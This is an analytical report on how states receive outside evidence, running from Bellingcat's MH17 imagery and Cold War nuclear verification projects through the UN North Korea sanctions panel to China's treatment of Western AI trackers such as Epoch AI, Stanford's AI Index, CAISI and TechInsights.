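The argument about dates did not depend on error level analysis. Bellingcat had also compared the Russian pictures with Google Earth images, and the vegetation suggested that the Russian pictures were taken earlier, though this relied on Google having dated its images correctly. In June Bellingcat bought an image of one of the sites taken by the American company DigitalGlobe on 17 July 2014, the day of the crash, and the ground did not match the ministry's picture. Anyone who distrusted Bellingcat could buy the same image, although a Russian official might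 not trust an American company's date either.

Because Bellingcat had named its technique and shown the results, Kriese could identify the faulty step, and readers could reject that step without rejecting the rest. In 2016 Jeffrey Lewis's team in California examined the pictures with specialised forensic software and also concluded that someone had altered them. This supported Bellingcat's conclusion but did not validate its original method.

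Openness also had a drawback, because opponents naturally concentrate on the weakest step an analyst publishes. Russia's foreign ministry, for example, took up the criticism of error level analysis in its 2016 letter. But publishing a conclusion without the reasoning would have been worse, as the arms maker Almaz-Antey later found in the Dutch court.

### What experiments have found

Americans say they want to know who pays for expertise. In a 2022 survey cited by the Quincy Institute, only 48% called think-tank and policy experts valuable to society, compared with 82% for doctors. The most common reason respondents gave for distrust was a suspected hidden agenda, followed closely by a lack of openness about funding. But people's explanations of their own distrust don't establish that disclosure would reduce it, and experiments suggest that disclosure can have unwelcome effects.

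Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers could study it up close and send them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and only some of their guessers knew this.

Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know of the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more, perhaps because they expected the guessers to mark their advice down or felt that they had given fair warning. Guessers who knew of the conflict did mark the advice down, but by too little, and they earned less than guessers who hadn't been told.

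Disclosing funding is more likely to distort judgments that nobody can easily check, such as what a building is for or how confident the analyst is, than facts such as the location of a missile silo. A think tank that has named its donors may feel freer to claim "near certainty". The experiment also used anonymous advisers who had no reputation to protect, so the effect is probably smaller for an institute that publishes every month.

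Trained readers can overreact to disclosure. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The 269 doctors who replied could tell good trials from bad ones. Yet the odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high if a drug company had funded the trial as if the US government had, and they discounted rigorous trials as well as weak ones. A foreign official who reads that the State Department paid for a study may likewise discount it, however good the evidence is.

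*Open science and public trust in science* (Rosman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether openness increases trust in research, using a survey of 504 people and an experiment on 588 in Germany. People trusted research more if the scientists had made their data and materials public, although the experiment's results were less consistent than the survey's. But openness did not make up for the trust lost when a private company had funded the research.

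The effect of disclosure may depend on readers' expertise. Schneider and colleagues (2022) showed people studies with or without badges for open research practices. Students and scientists trusted the studies with badges more than those without. The evidence did not support a similar effect among the general public, possibly because few people know what the badges mean.

None of these experiments involved a foreign government or a security dispute. They suggest that readers judge funding and openness separately, so a group can't expect to make up for a donor readers distrust by publishing its data, which help only if somebody uses them.

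### Who does disclosure persuade?

Nothing suggests that naming donors has made a target state more willing to accept a finding. Beijing treated ASPI's detailed financial disclosures as an admission of guilt. This resistance is unsurprising when the state already knows the truth.

Publishing methods has achieved slightly more. In 2016 it drew specific objections from Russia's foreign ministry, which moved the argument from the source of the evidence to its substance. But this is a single case, and the exchange did not last.

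Third states have more to gain from disclosure, because they may not know the truth and can use the disclosed material to find out. The most useful kind of disclosure depends on the analyst. Bellingcat gets only a tiny share of its money from governments, which is reassuring, and naming more of its large donors would reassure people more. ASPI's accounts can't make it look neutral, so its best chance of persuading an undecided government is to publish coordinates and images that the government's own experts can examine. ASPI's list of Xinjiang sites already lets them do this for the fortified compounds, though less so for the low-security ones.

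Governments outside the West have acted on open-source evidence at least once. After an oil spill off Tobago in February 2024, Bellingcat and its online volunteers identified the vessel responsible and its owners. The vessel had been under tow by a tugboat that then went missing, and they traced the tug to Angola. According to Bellingcat, authorities in Trinidad and Tobago and Angola worked together to arrest the tug, and an international compensation fund used the research. But Trinidad and Tobago was the victim and no major power stood accused, so neither government had much reason to ask who had paid for the work. The case shows that such evidence can be useful to third states, but it is little guide to whether disclosure would help in a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

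Courts benefit most from disclosure because they can make both sides explain themselves. When a method is published, a court can examine it by ordering a test or questioning an expert. The Dutch judges in the MH17 case relied on such checks instead of requiring neutral sources.

Bellingcat has tried to prepare its material for that kind of scrutiny. It worked with the Global Legal Action Network, a group of lawyers, to develop a procedure for investigating possible war crimes from online evidence. By the end of 2024, Bellingcat had logged more than 4,100 incidents of harm to civilians in Ukraine and located over 2,150 of them. It also supplied research to the International Criminal Court and to prosecutors in three Ukrainian regions.

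In February 2024 the two groups spent a week in Ukraine training judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Joanna Korner, a judge of the International Criminal Court, took part in a mock trial on whether a court should admit open-source evidence. The training may help judges tell good open-source work from bad. It is also awkward, because an organisation that supplies evidence was teaching some of the people who might have to rule on it. Including defence lawyers makes the arrangement fairer, but a Russian defendant could still reasonably ask for an expert with no connection to Bellingcat.

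## When have rival states accepted outside evidence?

Governments have occasionally done more than dismiss a rival's evidence. In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union let American scientists put instruments near its nuclear test site and on top of one of its warheads. Russia and China spent 15 years on a UN panel that reported on North Korea. China objected to American air-quality readings in Beijing while arranging to publish its own. Experts from rival nuclear states have worked together to estimate the world's stocks of bomb material. These cases differ in who collected the evidence and how much the government being monitored had agreed to beforehand.

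### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, halted nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to stop too. The Reagan administration refused, saying that nobody could verify a halt. It also accused Moscow of breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists could examine both claims because instruments can record the waves from an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, and the size of the waves indicates the explosion's power.

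Thomas Cochran was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the American group that produced the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*. He considered placing seismometers around the Nevada Test Site to detect secret American tests. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls realising that nobody would pay for this because it would look like favouring the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested monitoring both countries. The attempt ended when Vitaly Churkin, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, insisted that Cochran's letters to the two leaders also call on Reagan to stop testing.

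The same idea succeeded in Moscow a few months later. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, and Frank von Hippel of Princeton ran a workshop there in May 1986. Within a week of hearing Cochran's proposal, the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement with NRDC to jointly staff stations near each country's test site. By the end of August, American and Soviet seismologists were running three stations in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site, using mostly American instruments.

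It is less clear how far the Soviet state had agreed. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, said the government approved the basic idea before Velikhov signed. In the 2026 interview he said Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. Both can be true, because the military had not given in. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), two geophysicists, write in their history of the project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, that the defence ministry and the ministry in charge of nuclear weapons production both opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests. When the Americans reached Moscow in July with 20 tons of equipment, officials would not let them go on to Kazakhstan. Cochran got permission by signing a memorandum that called the recording of nuclear tests "not necessary"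 to the research.

That concession left a large gap in the data. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military officer flew to each station a few days before every test, and the teams shut down and sealed the instruments. At first the stations were off about half the time, partly because the teams had trouble getting back to restart them. Cochran pointed out that NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before, and that the project's purpose was to show that nobody could test in secret. But a government that can have the instruments switched off for one test could carry out another while they are off.

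The stations could still record earthquakes, quarry blasts, American tests in Nevada and chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons that the teams set off to calibrate them. The recordings showed that the old, hard rock of Kazakhstan carries seismic waves much better than the rock under Nevada. A Soviet explosion would therefore produce waves more than twice as large as an equally powerful American one at the same distance, and anyone who ignored the difference would overestimate the power of Soviet tests. *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990), a submission to the US Senate, cites a 1988 finding by Congress's technology office that Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

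Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists had already known most of this. Several American seismologists had disputed the accusation for years. Soviet readers had trouble following the argument because censors cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, even those that defended the Soviet Union. The project's main effect was on politicians. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, credit the Soviet display of openness with a "dramatic impact" on the House. All three took part in the scientific exchanges, so they have reason to rate the exchanges' influence highly. The Senate took another six years to agree to a halt.

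### Obstruction in Nevada

The American government was the more reluctant host. When NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites around the Nevada Test Site in 1986, the government delayed their visas, then said they could visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred method, which measures the shock wave close to an explosion. The Soviet government considered that method a way to stall a test ban and refused the condition. The scientists had to choose the sites in California from slides, rock samples and maps, and could stay for only seven days.

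In October 1987 American scientists lowered a seismometer into a 314-foot hole at Deep Springs, California, with no Soviet colleague present. They planned to send the recordings to the Soviet Union by courier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*. Soviet scientists did not work there until 1988, when they installed their own recording system beside the American one.

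Cochran told the newspaper that the Pentagon opposed the project. He said officials had stopped arguing that a test ban was impossible to verify and now said they needed tests to keep existing weapons reliable. If he was right, the evidence removed an objection to a ban without changing the policy, which suggests that verification was never the main reason for the policy.

NRDC's part ended because governments took over. In April 1988 an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey set up a government-funded programme with the same Soviet institute. The original stations moved away from the test site, and the network grew. In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol to the 1974 treaty, naming three Soviet stations for American measurements. Two of them, at Arti and Obninsk, had begun under NRDC's agreement with the Academy. Officers had been sealing the instruments three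 years earlier, but Cochran told the Senate that the network would also record every Soviet test.

This is the clearest case of a rival state first tolerating a private group's measurements and then writing them into a treaty. How much credit the private group deserves is unclear, because the two governments had run their own joint experiment with nuclear explosions at both test sites in 1988, and by then both wanted the treaty settled.

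### A warhead on the *Slava*

Cochran and Velikhov planned their next project on a flight back from Nevada. Moscow wanted limits on sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles and said inspectors could verify them. Washington, which was ahead in such missiles, disagreed. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with a single nuclear missile aboard and let five American physicists try to detect the warhead. *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) reports that neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders bring such a sensitive gamma-ray detector so near a warhead.

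Gorbachev reportedly gave the order himself. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, relates that Yuli Khariton, who ran a Soviet weapons laboratory, later told von Hippel that he had objected strenuously. The Soviet side chose the ship and the missile, allowed ten minutes of recording and had a KGB officer stand over the Americans to enforce the time limit. The Americans also recorded during "setup" and "calibration", and collected about 24 minutes of data.

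Their detector, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, identified both uranium and plutonium. A Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector picked up the warhead from about 70 metres. Two other Soviet instruments missed it, including one from an institute whose director had claimed that such detectors worked at a distance of kilometres. The experiment therefore also settled an argument among Soviet scientists.

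The two teams met in Moscow two days later and in Washington that December to exchange data. They agreed that portable detectors and the helicopter could find this type of missile as the navy normally carried it, and that shielding could make a warhead almost impossible to detect. The Soviet scientists' agreement on the second point is more credible because it made it harder for Moscow to argue that inspectors could verify limits on such missiles.

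The American government opposed the experiment because the navy feared it would set a precedent for Soviet inspectors on its own ships, as Cochran explains in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the top American military officer, was still citing the lack of an effective verification system as a reason to keep tactical nuclear weapons at sea. Two years later both countries promised to take them off surface ships anyway, with no joint checks. Scientists on both sides had accepted the experiment's findings, but the eventual decision didn't depend on them.

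Khariton may have had a point. The American team concluded that its data revealed nothing sensitive about the warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran was told that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had worked out the warhead's general type by comparing the data with their own designs. He did not think this harmed Soviet security, but a weapons designer could reasonably disagree.

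Velikhov also used the projects to open other secret sites. In 1987 he took American visitors, including three members of Congress, to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The US government said that the radar's location violated a treaty on missile defence and that it was meant for directing a battle. The visitors agreed about the violation but judged from the spacing of the receivers that the radar could only give early warning of an attack. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the government began to tear the radar down. However, the US government had made the accusation long before any private visitor saw the site.

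### Eight experts and a Russian veto

The UN Security Council set up its Panel of Experts on North Korea in 2009 to report on how countries were applying sanctions. The UN secretary-general appointed its eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. They always included experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. The powers that had to judge the evidence therefore had their own experts on the panel, but North Korea, the target state, had no seat and never agreed to the arrangement.

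The panel's twenty reports covered North Korea's weapons programmes, oil imports and illicit finance, and the last was 615 pages long. Some of the material evidently came from open sources, since Russia's representative complained in 2024 that the panel was analysing newspaper headlines and assessing poor-quality photographs. Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024) say in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, an analysis for the International Crisis Group, that most states broadly accepted the reports as impartial and reliable. Customs services used them to tighten controls, and companies used them to avoid breaking sanctions.

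The members often argued. Some outsiders suspected that not all of them were independent of their governments, and in later years the Chinese and Russian experts routinely questioned their colleagues' evidence. In 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report, which was unusual. In 2023 a report leaked before it reached the Council, and Chinese officials said the leak cast doubt on the members' respect for confidentiality.

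The footnotes may have made the rest of the report more believable, because a Chinese expert who disputes particular passages has had the chance to dispute the others. Beijing disliked the panel's occasional findings that Chinese companies and officials had broken the sanctions, but it still voted to renew the panel in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 the United States, Japan and South Korea offered Beijing fewer public reports, hoping to keep its support.

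Russia ended the panel on 28 March 2024 by vetoing its renewal. Thirteen members of the Council voted in favour and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia's representative said the panel "is now a weapon" and printed biased information that helped the West. The American representative said the real reason for the veto was the panel's recent reporting on Russia's violations.

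The timing favours the American explanation. Russia voted to renew the panel in March 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, when the same kinds of experts were doing the same kind of work. By 2024, however, Russia was importing North Korean shells and missiles for the war, and the panel had begun to write about them. But Green and colleagues also describe a broader Russian campaign against Western sanctions, and Russia had vetoed sanctions on Mali in August 2023. Countries outside the dispute seem to have trusted the panel more than Russia did. Guyana, Ecuador and Sierra Leone were among the Council members that regretted the veto.

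### The successor without Russia or China

In October 2024 the United States and ten allies or close partners, including South Korea and Japan, announced a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the UN panel's work. It first met in Washington in February 2025, and its members are governments, whereas the UN panel consisted of individual experts (38 North, *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring*, 2025). The team's first report covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia (Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, 2025). It combined information from the participating states, which sent the report to the Security Council.

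Pyongyang rejected the new team immediately. A senior official said that sanctions were not a concern, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea denounces new sanctions group; says sanctions not ‘a concern’* (2025). In June it called the team a "bogus group", according to TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia* (2025), and it later dismissed the team's findings on cyberattacks as "a fabricated story", the Daily Maverick reported. North Korea had been as hostile to the UN model. In May 2024 its UN ambassador predicted that any second or third expert panel would meet "self-destruction". Taking Russians and Chinese off the team gave Pyongyang a better legal argument, that the group had no UN mandate, but did not change its response.

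The difference is larger for Moscow and Beijing, which had argued with the UN panel from inside about particular pieces of evidence. The Diplomat's *Can the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team Tackle North Korea's Sanctions Evasion?* (2024) found that both showed little interest in cooperating with the panel's successor. Green and colleagues had already reported that Chinese officials were opposing any monitoring outside the Security Council. They considered it almost certain that both countries would dismiss such a body, even if it had safeguards for its independence.

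Russian and Chinese membership does not account for the whole difference. The UN panel also had a Security Council mandate, and it did most of its work before Russia needed North Korean weapons. The new team has neither those members nor the mandate, a weakness that the Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) stresses.

### A monitor on the embassy roof

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began using a monitor on its roof to measure PM2.5, particles small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. It posted hourly readings on Twitter. The Chinese government had not agreed to this. A reporter in Beijing wrote in The Christian Science Monitor that the readings were the only real-time indicator of what people there were breathing (*China to US embassy Stop telling people how bad the air is*, 2012).

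China's vice-minister for the environment, Wu Xiaoqing, told foreign missions on 5 June 2012 to stop publishing air-quality data, a few weeks after the American consulate in Shanghai had started measuring too. He said that only the government had the power to publish such data and that the embassies were breaking the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations. He also thought it unfair to judge a developing country's air by American standards, the Mail & Guardian reported. Chinese experts called a single monitor "unscientific", according to Eco-Business' *China says only it has right to monitor air pollution*, and the embassy acknowledged on its website that its equipment had limits.

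Some of these objections had merit. A monitor on one roof can't represent a city the size of Beijing. The complaint about standards concerned how to describe the readings. China allowed a daily average of 75 micrograms per cubic metre and the United States 35, according to Associated Press' *China tells US to stop reporting Beijing's bad air* (2012), so a day at 60 micrograms would meet the Chinese limit and far exceed the American one. In these reports Wu did not say that the monitor had measured the particles wrongly.

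By then his own government had ordered 74 cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, to monitor PM2.5 and publish the results that year. Wu had said in March that the whole country would follow by 2016 (AFP's *China tells embassies to stop issuing pollution data* (2012)). So China was adopting the measurement while rejecting the foreigners who had been publishing it. It was wary of independent Chinese monitoring too. Under draft rules, an approved organisation would have to check equipment before anyone could use it to monitor the environment, according to *State Monopoly of Environmental Quality Monitoring and Reporting* by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that follows human rights in China.

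The United States refused to stop tweeting its air quality readings from China. A State Department spokesman denied any breach of the convention and said that Chinese embassies were welcome to measure the air in Washington, according to AFP's *US won't stop tweeting China air quality readings* (2012). The monitors stood inside diplomatic compounds, so Beijing could hardly remove them without starting a much bigger dispute.

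The embassy may have shamed China into publishing, since four years of American readings came before the Chinese order, but domestic pressures could also explain the decision. Beijing's residents could see the smog, and the government said that it wanted to control pollution from coal and cars, for which it needed its own data. Isolating the embassy's influence would require comparing cities that had an American monitor with similar cities that didn't. Air is also an unusually easy subject to give way on, because China could publish PM2.5 figures without revealing any military secret, and millions of people had a personal interest in knowing them.

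### A panel that needs no government's permission

Von Hippel's talks with Soviet physicists in the 1980s also led to a more lasting organization. In January 2006 he and José Goldemberg of Brazil launched the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which studies plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that make nuclear weapons explode. Physics Today reported in 2015 that the panel ran on about $500,000 a year from two American foundations.

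An early report by the International Panel on Fissile Materials lists members from 16 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. R. Rajaraman, an Indian physicist, co-chaired the panel with von Hippel. The members have no right to inspect anything and mostly estimate from the outside. Each year the panel updated an inventory of how much fissile material every country had produced and kept, and shared its reports with governments and international organisations.

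The International Panel on Fissile Materials asks the same questions about every country. Its *Countries* section covers all nine nuclear-armed states, including Israel and the United States, which largely answers the complaint about selective attention. Its *Archive* lists a study of China's stockpile and Chinese translations of other reports. The panel's connections are still heavily American. Princeton researchers are prominent among its members and, like Open Nuclear Network in Vienna, it has the backing of an American foundation.

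Because no government granted the panel a mandate, none can veto its renewal, and it can continue as long as foundations fund it and its members want to take part. This independence also makes the panel weak evidence that governments accept outside estimates. Experts from hostile states have worked on the same estimates for years, but that doesn't show that Beijing or Islamabad believes them, and a Chinese member's participation doesn't commit China to anything.

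### What made the difference?

| Case | Experts from rival states? | Did the watched state control the measurement? | Was it reciprocal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan stations | Yes | Yes, it could shut them down until the rules changed | Yes, but late | Two stations entered a treaty protocol |
| *Slava* | Yes | Yes, it set the place and time | No American ship in return | Scientists agreed, the US Navy was unmoved |
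| UN panel | Yes, but no North Koreans | No | No | Russia and China took part until Russia's veto |
| Successor team | No | No | No | North Korea rejected it |
| Embassy monitor | No | No | Washington offered | China objected and published its own data |
| Fissile materials panel | Yes | No | It covers all nuclear-armed states | Experts cooperate, governments are not bound |

Including experts from rival states helped keep arguments focused on the evidence. Soviet and American scientists agreed on what the *Slava* measurements could and couldn't prove, and the Chinese expert on the UN panel wrote footnotes instead of calling the whole report a lie. But including these experts did not protect the panel once Russia became a subject of its reports. China adopted PM2.5 monitoring without a joint body, so having one wasn't necessary.

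Control of the instruments mattered most where the subject was secret. The Soviet military let foreigners measure near its test site only when it could seal the equipment, and it set the terms of the project on the *Slava*. This control made both projects possible but their evidence less complete. It also loosened over time, since the later network was to run during every test. China's preference for its own air monitors fits Podvig and Eveleth's expectation that states in arms control agreements will rely on data providers they control.

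Reciprocity seems to have mattered less to the Soviet Union than one might expect. It hosted American seismologists for well over a year before Soviet seismologists could work in Nevada, and it never got to test its detectors on an American ship by agreement, though Soviet scientists later told Cochran they had flown the helicopter past American warships anyway. The promise of equal treatment mattered more in the United States, where Cochran thought a one-sided project could not raise money. The American offer to let Chinese embassies measure Washington's air was fair, but it didn't address Beijing's objection that only the government had the right to publish such data.

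Domestic demand explains China's air data better than the other cases. In the Soviet Union, the demand for seismic stations came from a few scientists and a leader who wanted a test ban, but the military institutions subject to the monitoring opposed it.

Political timing could explain why most of these arrangements began and ended when they did, but any moment can be called favorable in hindsight. The evidence of a government's motives therefore has to come from before the event, as it does in two cases. Gorbachev had stopped testing nine months before the seismic agreement, so stations that showed a halt was verifiable would strengthen his position. Russia was buying North Korean weapons before it vetoed the panel that had begun to report on them. Both governments treated the evidence according to whether it was likely to help or hurt them.

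Access to the right person also mattered. Churkin and Velikhov heard much the same proposal within a few months, under the same leader. Churkin attached a demand that ruined it, while Velikhov took a risk and sought approval from Gorbachev's government. *The paradox of state strength*, a study of Soviet and Russian security policy, argues that foreign disarmament advocates and their Soviet allies had considerable success in the 1980s but less after 1989, even though the more open system gave them greater freedom to campaign. In a centralised state, one well-placed patron could overrule the generals. But an arrangement that depends on such a patron can end when the patron loses influence. The seismic stations outlasted NRDC's role because two governments had by then adopted them.

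## How does Beijing treat US and UK AI trackers today?

Most American and British AI trackers monitor China from outside and without an agreement, as the embassy monitor did with Beijing's air. Beijing's response to outside measurement has varied. State media have readily quoted Stanford University's annual AI Index, but the commerce ministry has forbidden anyone in China to send data to TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart. There is much less evidence about how Beijing treats the other trackers.

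### Who pays the trackers?

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to the group, a non-profit that makes estimates about computing power, data centres and the abilities of AI models. The listed donations total about $50 million since 2022. Roughly 96% came from Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. It gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone, and $2.7 million in March for a public tracker of data centres.

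Epoch AI also works for companies whose models it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and has advised Britain's technology ministry and the EU's AI Office. It seeks full editorial independence when choosing partners, though some of its advice to governments stays private. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a stake in the industry's success but not obviously in either country's.

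Epoch AI's best-known conflict of interest involved OpenAI, an American company that funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. For a time, OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems. Epoch AI called its handling of the disclosure a mistake and accepted that the exclusive access had reduced confidence in OpenAI's scores. A Chinese developer whose model ranked below OpenAI's could fairly have complained.

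METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, takes no money from AI companies, but it makes extensive free use of their models. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its donors include American foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

Stanford's AI Index collects data on research, models, investment and public opinion. It depends on gifts to the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index*. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee that includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google, but nobody from a Chinese institution. Stanford shares the raw data for free on Google Drive, which China blocks.

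Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analyses Chinese AI policy and translates Chinese documents. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor of more than $10 million. Smaller donors include Microsoft, Nvidia and Leidos, the defence contractor whose Australian arm also funds ASPI. Policymakers' questions help set the research agenda, and Dewey Murdick, who directed CSET for several years, came from the US Department of Homeland Security.

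Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that compares AI models, chips and cloud services, names its backers on its website but not its paying customers. One backer, Adam D'Angelo, has served on OpenAI's board.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

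| Tracker | Main funding | Government ties | AI company ties and staff | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | Has advised Britain and the EU | Projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | Dates and amounts of most large donations; some government work is private |
| AI Index | Gifts to Stanford HAI | American, British and EU policymakers cite it | Anthropic and Google people on its committee | Free raw data |
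| METR | Foundations and individuals | British funding, an EU contract and a place in a NIST consortium | Free model use, but no company money | Publishes research; names donors without amounts |
| CSET | Coefficient Giving, under its old name | Policymakers help to set its agenda | Gifts from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia | Donors in bands, some anonymous |
| Artificial Analysis | Private backers; customers not named | The Federal Reserve has cited it | Founders are former consultants | Publishes its methods |
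| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Part of the government | Tests companies' models | Releases some testing software |
| CAISI | US government | Part of the Commerce Department | Uses an OpenAI benchmark, among others | Publishes results; keeps at least one test private |

The private trackers look less dependent on the US government than ASPI's China research was. Epoch AI and METR list no US government donors, and CSET lists only a modest gift from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. They have closer links to American AI companies, which compete directly with Chinese ones. None of the three names a Chinese company or state body as a funder or partner.

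These organisations are also not fully independent of one another. Epoch AI supplied data for the 2026 AI Index and worked with METR on a software benchmark. Jean-Stanislas Denain, whom the Index thanks for Epoch AI's data, is now on METR's technical staff. If Epoch AI miscounted a Chinese company's chips, the error could spread to other trackers, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the count was right.

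### Stanford's good news for China

The 2026 AI Index, published on 13 April, contained many findings that Beijing could quote. Stanford HAI concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". The two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model was ahead by only 2.7%. China led in publications, citations, patents and factory robots.

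The United States still produced more of the best models and more influential patents. It also attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion for China, though the Index says the Chinese figure probably understates the country's spending because it excludes government funds.

Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) put China's strengths in the headline, and a Chinese government website republished the story. But the article also reported that the United States produced more top-tier models and outspent every other country. It was more cautious about model performance than Stanford's AI Index, describing the gap between the two countries as "narrowing" where the Index called it closed.

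Other Chinese outlets were less restrained about the gap. Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) opened with the gap. China Services Info, a Chinese website, called the report a turning point that signalled the end of a long-assumed American lead, and mentioned that the previous year's Index had found the United States still dominant.

Chinese researchers use the Index too. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) describes it as one of the most comprehensive publications on AI. A 2025 AI safety report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, cites it while discussing how fast-improving models might stop following human values, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey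 Ding's ChinAI newsletter. The CAICT report's four authors' affiliations included China's industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

This comes closer to acceptance than any headline about China's rank, because people attached to two Chinese ministries relied on an American tracker to think about a danger. But the Index's figures compare AI with human performance and contain no accusations, so Beijing had nothing to lose by trusting them. Praise for Chinese AI from an American university is also more credible because it goes against American interests, which gives Chinese media a strong reason to quote it.

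### Low marks from Washington

CAISI's findings are a harder test, since they make Chinese AI look weak. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He also promised that his department would ensure continued American leadership, so the evaluators' loyalties were obvious to Chinese readers.

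CAISI later judged a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the best American models, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports. That eight-month gap can be consistent with Stanford's 2.7% gap in scores, because a lead of a few per cent on one test could take months to build.

The estimated lag also depends on which abilities CAISI chose to test. CAISI combined its test results using an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. One of the tests, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite software tools in a different programming language. CAISI has kept its contents private, which prevents developers from training their models on the questions but also prevents DeepSeek or the Chinese government from checking whether the questions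 are fair.

Another CAISI measure, the more politically named "CCP alignment score", is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored about 26% when it answered in Chinese and 7% in English. Censorship is reasonable to measure because it affects what users learn, but a Chinese official could easily dismiss the score as propaganda.

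No official Chinese reply to the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation has come to light. Beijing may have ignored it, or a spokesperson may have answered at a briefing that drew little attention. Chinese media quote flattering rankings, but there is no good example of Beijing attacking an AI tracker for an unflattering one. It is unclear whether Chinese officials quote, ignore or distrust Epoch AI, METR, CSET, Artificial Analysis and the British institute.

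### The ban on sending data to TechInsights

Beijing went much further against TechInsights, which collects physical evidence about AI hardware. On 9 October 2025 the commerce ministry put the firm on its "unreliable entity list" with 13 other foreign organisations. Most were defence companies, but Bloomberg Law's *China Adds More Foreign Entities to Unreliable Entity List* (2025) also names Recorded Future, which sells cyber threat intelligence, and the Halifax International Security Forum, which holds an annual conference.

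The order took effect immediately. It barred the listed organisations from trade with China and new investment there, and forbade people and organisations in China to do business or cooperate with them, in particular by sending them data or sensitive information. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters, notes in *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025) that earlier listings had mainly restricted trade and investment, and thinks the ministry probably added the data ban with TechInsights in mind. The order names ten companies in the TechInsights group, including its Japanese, Korean and American branches.

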